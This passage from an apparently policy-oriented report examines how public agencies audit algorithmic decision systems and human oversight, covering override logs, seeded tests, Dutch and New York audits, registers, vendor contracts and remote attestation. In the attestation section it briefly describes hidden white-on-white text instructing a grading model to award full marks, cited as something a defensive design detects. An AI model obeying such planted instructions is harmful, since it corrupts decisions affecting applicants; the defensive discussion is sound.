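Barcelona Activa's analysts left so few records that Galdón-Clavell could not judge their decisions separately. Agencies that want to know whether human oversight works have to plan ahead to test it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments. An inspector with a checklist confirms that reviewers have had training, know about automation bias and can stop the system. This takes few resources, but reviewers may meet every condition and still miss most errors. An experiment measures whether reviewers catch errors, but it takes time and expertise, and an agency may have to repeat it whenever the software or staff change.

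Override logs are a sensible start. They should record each decision, the reviewer's reason, the time spent and the group the affected person belongs to. In the earlier example, auditors could see from such a log that caseworkers cleared 30 of the 40 flagged native speakers but only 20 of the 40 flagged immigrants.

Auditors can't tell from a log which decisions were right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, notes that a record of approvals alone looks the same whether reviewers examined the work or rubber-stamped it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases closely as well as measuring override rates.

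Experienced staff can do that by blindly reviewing a random sample of claims, as an agency would in a trial. In the example, they might find that of the 20 immigrants whose flags caseworkers upheld, ten were honest, compared with one of the ten native speakers. The sample should include claims that the caseworkers cleared, or the agency will learn only about wrongful suspensions. Second reviewers make mistakes too, especially if they share their colleagues' assumptions, so it helps to have two of them decide some cases independently.

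Seeded test cases avoid that problem because the agency knows the right answer in advance. It could write a fictitious claim with a late wage report, flag it as high risk, and see whether the caseworker finds the payslips. It also needs fictitious claims that do contain fraud, to see whether caseworkers clear flags they should keep. Suppose caseworkers clear 30 of 50 wrong flags and 5 of 50 correct ones in the test. If 30 per cent of the agency's flags on actual claims are wrong, they would rightly clear about 18 of every 100 flags and wrongly clear about 7.

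Airports have used this method for years. Software projects pictures of weapons or bombs onto X-ray images of real bags, records whether the security officer notices, and gives the officer immediate feedback. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 officers over four years. Officers who did better were also more likely to catch testers carrying real prohibited items through security. The projected images therefore measured a real skill, even though officers in an earlier study had found about a third of them unrealistic.

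It took about 100 images per officer to get a score with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this formula, an agency would need about 170 test cases per person to reach a reliability of 0.8 and nearly 390 to reach 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the score has consequences for that person.

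Few benefits offices could manage that. If the hypothetical agency added six test claims to its 200 flagged claims each week, it would take four months to reach 100 for the whole team. That would be enough to estimate the team's performance to within about ten percentage points, but not enough to discipline anyone. A fictitious claim also takes longer to create than a picture of a knife, and officials may reasonably disagree about the right answer. Seeded cases suit factual errors, such as a misdated payslip, better than matters of judgement, such as whether a child is safe.

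Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then an experiment if the checklist is inconclusive. This makes sense for low-risk systems but gives the checklist too much weight for high-stakes ones. They themselves warn that, without concrete standards, an agency could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

### One audit or continuous monitoring

In Barcelona, the gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. An auditor would have reported a serious problem in 2017 and a small one in 2022. Galdón-Clavell found no record that anyone had retrained the software or tried to narrow the gap. She concludes that agencies should monitor fairness continuously as well as auditing it periodically.

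Amsterdam's experience supports her. Before the live pilot of Smart Check, the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register listed the bias analysis among the system's advantages. During the pilot, from June to August 2023, the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than foreigners. It also led to more investigations but did not find faulty applications at a noticeably higher rate. The city abandoned it that November. If officials had relied on the test they ran before the pilot, they would have kept using a model with biases they did not know about.

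The change in Barcelona also shows how monitoring can mislead. The share of all candidates who made a shortlist fell from about 18 to about 9 per cent over the same years, probably because more people competed for each vacancy. Halving both women's and men's rates would have cut the gap between them to about 3.3 percentage points without changing women's chances relative to men's. The rest of the fall in the gap looks like a real improvement. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from about 0.69 to 0.87, but nobody knows whether analysts became fairer or the mix of candidates and jobs changed.

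Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An agency that compares 20 groups every month, using the usual 5 per cent standard of significance, should expect about one alarm a month by chance. Staff who know which figure their managers watch may improve that figure alone, for example by adding women to shortlists for jobs they are unlikely to get. A dashboard that nobody has the authority to act on can give managers the same false security as a nominal reviewer.

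These are reasons to design monitoring carefully rather than to do without it. The agency can track a few measures chosen in advance, look at ratios as well as gaps, and require an alarm to last several months before investigating. It should also decide who may suspend the system. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, but Galdón-Clavell notes that the deployer generates much of the necessary information, such as who made a shortlist. A public body that leaves monitoring to its vendor will therefore learn mostly about the software rather than the whole decision process.

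### Questions an audit cannot settle

An auditor can calculate how a model performs on each measure of fairness, but choosing between the measures means deciding who should bear the harm from mistakes. Courts decide separately whether a disparity is unlawful. EU law allows a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, and statistics are only part of that assessment.

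People can also agree on the measurements but disagree about the system. Amsterdam consulted experts and people the model would affect, tested for bias, and added safeguards. An article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund says the city more or less followed every recommendation for ethical AI. The pilot's manager was proud of the result, while others doubted that any algorithm could make such decisions fairly.

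An audit also cannot establish that a policy is just. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues consider sound modelling necessary but not sufficient, because an algorithm can also strengthen an institution with unjust goals. Even if the Dutch tax authority's risk model had made equally few mistakes about every nationality, the authority could still have demanded full repayment over one missing receipt.

Audits can make such disputes more precise by measuring the burden a policy imposes. DUO visited 2,810 students in 2014 and found that 1,570 of them, about 56%, were entitled to their grants. Those figures do not determine whether the government should send inspectors to the homes of 56 honest students for every 44 others it catches.

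## Outside auditors, public registers and access to evidence

An agency that commissions an audit of itself, as DUO did, chooses and pays the auditor and helps decide what the auditor examines. Funding can limit what even a careful auditor finds. The funding for the Barcelona Activa audit covered only bias and fairness, so Galdón-Clavell noted possible problems with privacy and governance but did not assess them. Auditors who want repeat business also have a reason to please their client. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or the model that produces the most favourable figures.

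An auditor's independence is a matter of degree. An audit firm may own no shares in the vendor but still depend on the agency for its next contract. A state audit office usually has its own budget and chooses its own subjects, so an agency cannot easily influence it. But independent auditors also need evidence, and their findings make little difference unless they reach someone who can make the agency fix the system, stop using it or explain publicly why it will not.

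### What auditors may see

Auditors with "black-box" access can submit cases to a system and see its outputs. With "white-box" access, they can inspect the model and often its training data. "Outside-the-box" access covers the organisation's records of how it developed the system and how staff use it.

| Access | What auditors could find | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | A claim scores higher when the claimant has two employers instead of one | Why the model does this, and what caseworkers do with the score |
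| Model and data | Most of the fraud records came from people with several employers, because investigators chose to check them | Whether caseworkers correct the mistaken flags |
| Organisational records | The manager based the threshold on staffing, and a caseworker had thirty files to clear in a day | The bias in the training records |

Auditors who see only outputs also have to trust that the agency has given them the version of the system it really uses. Access to records helps only if the agency keeps them. In Barcelona, a right of access could not have recovered the analysts' reasons, because nobody had recorded them.

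### The Dutch tests of nine algorithms

In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the state's independent auditor, reported in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* that six of the nine did not meet basic requirements. The government had no such requirements of its own; the auditors had drawn these up the year before in consultation with many public bodies.

The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), summarises the results for twelve elements in four areas:

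- Governance: clear responsibilities, risk assessments, agreements with outside suppliers, and monitoring
- Model and data: checks for bias in each
- Privacy: an impact assessment, no unnecessary data, and a privacy policy
- IT management: control over who can use and change the system, and backups

An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one important element.

| Organisation | What the algorithm helps to do | Result and main weakness |
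|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Judge medical fitness to drive | Met the requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Send traffic fines to the right address | Met the requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alert municipalities to welfare payments they should check | Met the requirements |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assess businesses' claims for COVID-19 support | Failed: IT management |
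| Tax authority's benefits department | Award housing benefit | Failed: IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assess state pension claims | Failed: IT management |
| Police | Predict where and when incidents are likely | Failed: no check for bias, no privacy assessment |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Find out whether a foreigner is already registered | Failed: unclear agreements with its supplier |
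| National Office for Identity Data | Judge the quality of passport photos | Failed: unclear agreements with its supplier, no privacy assessment |

The auditors chose algorithms with large effects and a high risk of misuse, so these results do not mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail. The failures also differ in seriousness. The three organisations with weak IT management could not show that only authorised employees had access to the data and the algorithm. This is dangerous, but it does not show that they had paid the wrong pensions. Four of the six algorithms that failed were technically simple.

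A pass also has limits, because the auditors tested whether an organisation had taken measures to control its risks and did not follow cases through to their outcomes. For one algorithm, the model for COVID-19 support, they also studied the surrounding process through interviews and documents. The software approved low-risk applications automatically and passed the rest to officials, with advice on what to look at. Only an official could reject an application. But the agency had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what it awarded, so the Algemene Rekenkamer could not tell whether the agency was approving and rejecting the right applications, which an end-to-end audit would have had to establish.

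The Netherlands Court of Audit sent its report to both houses of parliament, and the state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The police and the migration service were less cooperative. The court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) calls their response "particularly worrying" and urges the responsible minister to make them address the risks. The court depends on ministers and parliament to enforce its recommendations.

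State audits can also come too late. The auditors first selected the risk model from the childcare benefits scandal, but dropped it because the tax authority had stopped using it in July 2020. They pointed out that checking applications without the model takes more staff.

### Later state audits

Two years later the same auditors surveyed 70 Dutch government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems in use, in testing or abandoned. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems against their benefits. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, they did not know whether performance met expectations. They also had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, since the EU's new rules impose extra conditions on high-risk ones. The survey relied on self-reporting, so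 it may well understate the problems. In February 2026 Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reported faults in the tools used to judge whether offenders would reoffend.

Audit offices in other countries have examined results. Poland's looked at the profiling of job seekers, and Britain's looked at the savings from DWP's Advances model. A complete state audit would both examine results and apply the Dutch tests, because an agency can save money with a system it controls badly.

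In 2023 an audit by New York's state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI in New York City's agencies, including the police and child services. His office's follow-up found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city had defined AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess risks, but some of the assessments were voluntary and there was still no formal process for complaints from the public. The city was also supposed to have a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026. As of August, it had budgeted for six posts there but had announced little else.

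DiNapoli's office has also audited four state agencies. According to Government Technology, the office found that safeguards had not kept pace with the use of AI, for example in monitoring prisoners' phone calls.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City also has a law that requires audits but leaves most of the important choices to the organisation under audit. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required private employers and city agencies to have certain hiring and promotion software audited every year for bias by race and sex. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the software. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer selects and pays the auditor.

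The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score 40 per cent of the weight and an interview 60 per cent is therefore exempt, even if another employer must audit the same software. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation can avoid the duty by describing the human role as large enough.

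For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 per cent). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use such software and others may have decided that the law does not apply to them. Outsiders cannot tell which of these explanations applies to a given employer, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

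Of the 386 disparate impact ratios in the published reports, 96 per cent were above the usual benchmark of 0.8. This is a share of ratios, although Galdón-Clavell describes it as a share of audits. Employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. The law sets no minimum ratio, but publishing a low one could help someone sue for discrimination. The maximum fine for not publishing is $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues note that a lawsuit can cost far more.

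By November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Most reported no ratios below 0.8, but many lacked data on candidates' race or sex. Including the candidates whose data is missing could push a ratio below 0.8. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 60 candidates did not state their sex, and 15 of them advance. If all 60 were women, the women's rate would fall from 45 to 37.5 per cent and the ratio to 0.75.

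For software that scores candidates, auditors count how many in each group score above the median. Few employers use the median as their cutoff. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio of the two groups' rates is 1. But an employer that interviews only the top 20 might see 16 men and 4 women.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also does not specify how auditors gain access to the software, what evidence they should collect, or whether they must examine the software alone or the whole decision process. Most employers lease their software, so neither they nor their auditors can normally see the vendor's model and training data.

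Enforcement has also been weak. The city's consumer and worker protection department investigates complaints, but candidates seldom know enough to complain. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. The comptroller's staff made test calls about such software to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of them never reached the department. The department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

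Local Law 144 still produced information that nobody outside the companies had before. Its failures have fairly clear remedies. A law could cover every system that influences the decision, give auditors a right to the vendor's data, and require employers to file their reports with a regulator with enough staff to read them.

### What registers leave out

A public register lists the algorithms that government bodies use, so that auditors, journalists and the people affected know what to ask. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one. Registers depend on agencies to supply the information. The Dutch organisations had published 5 per cent of their 433 systems in the national register, although many were experiments or internal tools. New York City publishes a yearly list and documented a record number of tools in March 2026, but the comptroller found that the list was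 still incomplete because agencies decide what to report.

Canada's federal register, released in November 2025, covers 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may use no AI, but readers cannot tell from the register. Das and colleagues also could not find an entry named Chinook, a tool that immigration staff use in processing visas and permits. It may be listed under another name, but an applicant who had read about Chinook in the news would not find it.

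The entries that do exist often lack detail, and about a quarter do not specify what data the system uses. One of the most consequential systems, Fuzzy Search, helps border officers identify high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the matches. A traveller stopped because of a mistaken match could not learn from the entry whether the match was a hint or automatically triggered a check. Das and colleagues studied only the register, so the border agency may have good procedures that it has not described there.

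Britain asks departments for more information under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, including how a tool fits into the decision, what staff review, what training they need and how people can appeal. These records are a better basis for an audit, though departments still write their own. DWP, for example, has explained how it compares the Advances model with random selection, but readers would need the underlying cases to check the result.

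Entries can also go out of date, as Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check did when the model's bias reversed during the pilot. A useful entry would therefore give the date of the last test, the error rates and the share of results that officials changed. It would also identify who can suspend the system and link to the full audit.

### Contracts with vendors

An agency cannot give auditors information that its vendor is entitled to withhold. The Dutch office for identity data had outsourced the development and management of its photo software. Its contract contained no clear agreements about the algorithm, so the office itself could not see how the software worked. It could not check whether the software still worked as intended or whether it treated people's photos unequally. Barcelona Activa was in a similar position with its vendor.

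The judicial collection agency, which met the Dutch requirements, handled its dependence on others better. It gets vehicle owners' details from another public body. The two had a written agreement on the quality of that service, and the agency regularly monitored its availability, performance and faults.

An agency can best secure such terms before signing, when the vendor still wants the sale. A contract could give the agency and its auditors the right to see test results, inspect the model and export logs. It could also require the vendor to announce updates in advance, so that the agency can test them, and to supply evidence if someone challenges a decision in court. The agency must then use these rights. The Netherlands Court of Audit recommends continuously monitoring whether suppliers keep to their agreements.

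A small town has little power to demand special terms from a large company. Even Canada's federal government depends heavily on a few suppliers. Microsoft provides 46 of the systems in the government's register. Public bodies could negotiate together or adopt the same standard terms, so a vendor that refused would lose many customers instead of one.

### Proving which model ran

Even with a good contract, an auditor may inspect one version of a model while the agency uses another, because of a mistake, an unannounced update or deceit. Remote attestation can detect this without revealing the model to the people checking. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes it for public bodies that use a language model to help score grant applications before a human panel decides.

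The method relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. It works as follows:

1. The agency records the hash of the approved model, its instructions and its scoring criteria.
2. It runs the model in a protected area of a computer's processor, which even the computer's operator cannot read or change.
3. The processor calculates a hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that the auditor can trace to the chip's manufacturer. The signed report includes a new number chosen by the auditor, so that the agency cannot reuse an old report.
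4. The auditor checks the signature, the number and whether the hash matches the approved version.
5. For each application, the system signs a record that links the hashes of the document and the model to the time and the result.

If someone changed a score afterwards, it would no longer match the record. Bicakci's design also checks applications for hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page telling the model to award full marks, and records what it finds.

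As Bicakci stresses, none of this shows that a score is fair or correct. In the hypothetical benefits case, attestation would confirm that the approved model gave the claim a score of 82 and that nobody had altered the input. But the input would still contain two months' pay for July, and the record would not show that the caseworker never opened the payslips. Attestation also depends on the security of the chip and on someone having properly examined the approved version. A zero-knowledge proof would let the agency prove mathematically that it ran a certain model without revealing the model, but Bicakci considers that this still takes too much computation for large language models.

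Attestation is most useful as a supplement to an audit, because it can show that the audit's findings about one version of an algorithm apply to the decisions people received.

### Secrecy, gaming and cost

Vendors object that audits would expose their trade secrets. A competitor could profit from a published model, but an auditor can examine it under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the results. When a vendor refuses even this, the agency has to decide whether it can justify using software that no independent party has examined. In Britain, since *Bridges*, a public body cannot use a vendor's secrecy as an excuse for not checking for bias.

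Agencies worry more that people will game the system. Bicakci argues that grant applicants who knew the scoring criteria in detail would write for the model instead of proposing better science. The danger depends on what people can change. Claimants who learn that a fraud model uses age cannot change their age, but if they learn that it ignores claims below £500, they can ask for £499. An agency can therefore publish the kinds of data a model uses and the model's error rates, while showing exact thresholds only to auditors. Secrecy also harms honest people, such as the Polish job seekers who could not correct answers they were not allowed to see.

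Opening a system to outsiders creates security risks, particularly when it contains personal data. But the Dutch audit found that six of the nine organisations did not know which of their own employees had access to the algorithm and its data. An agency that fixes this can also control and record what an auditor sees. Auditors do not always need individual records. The DUO investigation, for example, used group totals from Statistics Netherlands.

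Thorough audits are expensive, and no state audit office could examine every algorithm. Some of the work is avoidable. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding New York's bias audits and copying their figures into a usable form, partly because employers used different formats and sometimes replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They recommend a central archive and a standard format. Auditors can also concentrate on high-risk systems, as the Dutch did, but they should still examine a random sample of the systems that agencies call low-risk, because agencies have a reason to choose that label.

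## What human decision-makers should do instead

When auditors, courts and elected bodies also help control an algorithm, an official no longer has to catch all its errors alone, and her agency can ask what it needs her for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers who require a human rarely say what that person is there to do. The paper lists nine roles a person might have, which the table illustrates with tasks from a benefits office.

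| Role | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Finds the late wage report and restores the payment | Evidence, and power to change the result |
| Resilience | Keeps payments going when the software fails, or shuts it down | Practice without the software, and authority to stop it |
| Justificatory | Explains to a claimant why her payment stopped | Insight into the software's reasons |
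| Dignitary | Listens to the claimant and treats her as a person | Time and attention |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | Control over it |
| Stand-in | Shows that the agency has done something about automation | Only to be present |
| Friction | Slows the software down by approving each suspension | Power to delay |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that software might have replaced | Only to be present |
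| Interface | Helps claimants to use the system | Knowledge of the system and of claimants' problems |

A person who fills one role well may be useless in another, partly because the roles require different powers. Crootof and colleagues note that someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who explains decisions must understand the algorithm but need not be able to change anything, and someone who is there to take the blame needs no power at all. The clerk at a motor vehicle office, one of their examples, can listen politely but cannot correct a mistake when the computer will not let her do what people ask.

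The roles also require different skills. A caseworker may be good with distressed claimants but bad at noticing that two wage reports overlap. A statistician who never meets a claimant can compare thousands of flags and find a bias that no caseworker could see in a single file.

Michigan's MiDAS system illustrates the corrective role. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93 per cent of its automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. Human review may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. The reviewers also still let through many false accusations.

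Agencies may be reluctant to admit to some of these roles. A profession that wants to protect its jobs has a reason to argue that people catch errors, even if better software would catch more. Crootof and colleagues want organisations to state a reviewer's real purpose openly, since nobody can measure whether the reviewer succeeds without knowing that purpose. They suggest that regulators could apply less scrutiny to organisations that define the role honestly, and fine those that refuse.

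### Aziz Huq and Reuben Binns on human judgement

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq (not Samiul Huq, who wrote about the *Tameside* duty) doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), he concludes that four arguments for this right fail to justify it. Three are that a human might decide more accurately, let people take part and hear reasons, or consider them as individuals. The fourth is that automation might have wider harmful effects on society, such as shifting power. He adds that people design and deploy the software, so the dispute is about when humans are involved.

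Human judgement helped in one of his examples and did harm in another. In Arkansas, Catherine Taylor lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, but in 2018 the city yielded to community pressure and returned to human judgement, which had a far lower hit rate.

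Letting people appeal to a human can also increase errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Aziz Huq imagines that most complaints about an algorithm's grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. If human reviewers raise those marks, the overall error rate goes up. He therefore wants reviews to examine both individual cases and how the whole tool performs.

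He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 per cent of the people it gives a 30 per cent risk turn out to do what it predicted. His right also covers due process, privacy and equality. But a claimant would struggle to prove poor calibration from her own file, so the right depends on audits. Good calibration would also do little to help a claimant who was among the 70 per cent who had done nothing wrong.

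Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human involvement on a different ground, individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can provide this. A machine-learning model works by generalising from past cases, so more data would improve its generalisations without enabling it to provide individual justice.

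Suppose a claimant missed an appointment because her father was dying. A model could estimate how often people who miss appointments are committing fraud, but an official has to decide whether her reason was good enough. Officials generalise too, and Lipsky found that overworked ones rely on stereotypes, so human decisions make individual justice possible but do not guarantee it. Binns also acknowledges that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that it can be unfair if some people's cases get more human judgement than others'.

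The two positions are closer than they look, because Aziz Huq would also keep machines out of decisions that require ethical judgement or lack a measurable outcome to predict. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes him as favouring better decisions, whether by humans or machines, and suggests that the public's preference for human ones may fade. If it does, arguments based on that preference will weaken, but Binns's argument does not depend on it.

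One case often contains both kinds of question. Software can calculate whether a claimant's income exceeded the limit, and an official can decide whether she had a good excuse for reporting it late. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, but they also find that humans often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. It may therefore be better to give officials questions of their own than to have them check the software's answers.

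Academic advisers at Georgia State University, a public university, seem to have used individual judgement well. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied a randomised trial in which 520 new students had specially trained advisers, regular reviews and software that warned of academic trouble, while 517 had ordinary advisers. After four years, the first group had earned six more credits on average and had higher grades. Their advisers often recorded things the university's data could not show, such as money worries and career plans. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of these advisers' interventions plausibly drew on such information.

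Real expertise would produce the result behind that estimate, but other factors could produce it too. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the advisers' judgement from that of the extra attention they gave. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial with significant benefits, which suggests that other universities could not get the same results just by buying the software.

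### Four conditions and the duties that follow

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024), as summarised by EDPS, identifies four things that someone reviewing an algorithm's results needs: power to intervene, access to relevant information, freedom to act and fitting intentions. The reviewer can secure hardly any of these herself, so each implies a duty for her organisation.

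The organisation must give the human decision-maker a way to change or stop a result before it takes effect. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, failed to do this in 2020, when it used an algorithm to adjust the grades that schools had predicted. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

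The reviewer needs access to information, so the organisation must show them the original evidence, such as payslips, along with the main reasons for the result and what information the software lacks.

A reviewer may be allowed to override an algorithm but not feel free to do so, as in Poland's job centres. The organisation should promise not to punish reasonable overrides that turn out to be wrong. It should also treat failing to correct an obvious error as seriously as making a mistaken correction.

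A reviewer has fitting intentions when they want to protect the people the system affects. An organisation cannot order employees to care, but it can remove incentives that reward indifference. EDPS reports that during Robodebt many Australian employees passed debt notices without proper review while working under targets that favoured volume over accuracy. Conscientious checking would not have made the scheme lawful, so employees also need a safe way to report a fault in the whole system.

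*Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, a FedScoop opinion article about American federal agencies by the lawyer Arthur Sidney, argues that reviewers also need expertise and time. Sidney wants a designated official who can suspend the system and accept responsibility when it fails. Such an official is a useful addition to the four conditions, because a caseworker who finds the same error in twenty files should be able to get the software stopped instead of correcting each file.

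### Design measures and their evidence

Even under good conditions, reviewers can rely too much on a score or ignore it too often. Agencies have several ways to reduce these mistakes, though strong evidence from real offices supports only a few of them.

One option is for officials to record a provisional decision before they see the algorithm's score, and then confirm or change that decision. EDPS reports that some radiologists work this way with AI, and that it can reduce automation bias where there is no urgency. It takes extra time, and people may cling to their first answer. But auditors can use the records to see how often the score changed someone's mind, and check in a sample of cases whether the change was right. The agency should hold back only the score, since officials need all the evidence for their first decision.

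Another approach is to have people review only the cases the algorithm is least certain about. In the earlier example, reviewers who corrected half of the errors but wrongly changed 8 per cent of the correct results turned 100 errors into 122. If they reviewed only the 200 least certain of the 1,000 cases, and these contained 70 of the errors, they would correct 35 and add about 10, leaving 75 errors.

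However, software may not detect when a case is uncertain. EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases unless its designers have built it to do so. A model trained on biased fraud records can assign high confidence to wrong predictions. Simple rules can catch some of these cases, such as one that sends a claim to a caseworker when one month shows no pay and the next shows double. In the calculation above, 30 errors would remain among the 800 cases nobody reviewed, so the agency should also check a random sample of those and let claimants ask for a person. Without these safeguards, routing would produce the uneven access to human judgement that concerns Binns.

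Agencies often require written reasons for overrides. These reasons help auditors and give the claimant something to challenge, but in Poland the requirement made it quicker to agree with the software than to disagree. An agency could remove this imbalance by asking for a one-sentence reason for every decision. At two minutes each, the hypothetical agency would spend less than seven hours a week on its 200 flagged claims. Requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides creates a similar obstacle, although Allegheny County's call workers still rejected some wrong scores.

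A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes. EDPS distinguishes between a colleague who checks the first decision and two people who decide separately. People who decide separately are less likely to influence each other. The rule for combining their decisions also matters a great deal. Suppose two reviewers, each as good as those in the last example, independently examine all 1,000 cases.

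| Who can change the result | Errors missed | Correct results spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One reviewer | 50 | 72 | 122 |
| Either of two reviewers | 25 | 138 | 163 |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 75 | 6 | 81 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree before changing the algorithm's result turns harmful review into useful review, while letting either change it alone makes review more harmful. The benefit would be smaller with real colleagues than with fully independent reviewers, because colleagues share training, information and prejudices. Requiring agreement also leaves more of the algorithm's errors in place, so it would be a poor choice if those errors are much more harmful than the reviewers' own. Some agencies may prefer to let either reviewer pause a suspension but require both to agree before it goes ahead.

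Automation bias persisted after training in some of the research that Green cites, but EDPS points to research in which people became less biased after experiencing the system's failures during training. These findings are compatible if experiencing a failure teaches people more than being warned about one. Training should also keep people able to decide without the algorithm. In 2009, Air France Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had not been adequately trained for this and lost control, and all 228 people on board died. A benefits office can keep its staff in practice by giving them some cases without the algorithm's score.

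All of these measures take time, and EDPS cites research finding that time pressure can make automation bias worse. Protected time means that managers set a minimum time for reviews and do not shorten it when work piles up. If the hypothetical agency's software flagged 300 claims in a week instead of 200, the manager would have to raise the threshold, find more staff or let payments continue while claims waited. Otherwise reviews would get shorter without anyone having decided that they should.

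### Designing for reviewers who fail

Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that institutions should assume their overseers may be incompetent, biased or self-interested. He calls this "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Voters do not rely on politicians being good people; they also rely on elections, courts and limited terms of office. EDPS lists his six principles:

- Justification: the organisation explains in a report why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
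- Periodic mandates: overseers such as auditors and review panels serve limited terms or rotate.
- Collective decisions: several people or bodies share the oversight.
- Limited competence: each institution has a narrow mandate, so none controls everything.
- Accountability in law: people can challenge the oversight in court.
- Transparency: the organisation reveals how oversight works, whether the overseers themselves use AI and how well they did in tests.

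These principles protect against failures that the four conditions do not cover. An agency may wrongly believe that its reviewers have good intentions, and a rotating panel with published test results gives outsiders a chance to find out. But rotation can remove experienced reviewers who know, for example, which employers report wages late, so it makes more sense for the panel that supervises reviewers than for every caseworker.

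Laux accepts that his principles would not remove all risk. The EDPS adds that the principles may fail if the organisation's norms are biased, since colleagues who share a prejudice can agree on a discriminatory decision. At least some members of a review panel should therefore come from outside the agency.

### Language models and agents in casework

Most research on human review concerns scores and recommendations, which an official can compare with the file. If a language model summarizes the file, the official may never open the original.

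Suppose the hypothetical agency introduces such summaries. The caseworker for the claimant with the late wage report reads that she has two employers, that her July income was above the limit and that she has made no previous errors. Every statement is true, but the summary leaves out that one shop reported her June wages in July, the fact that would have kept her payment going. Links from each statement to its source would help the caseworker find false statements, but not this omission. To find it, he would have to read the file, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

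Clear writing may make this problem worse. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with advice from a machine-learning model. Their accuracy fell significantly when wrong advice came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A fluent summary could have the same effect, though the experiment did not test this.

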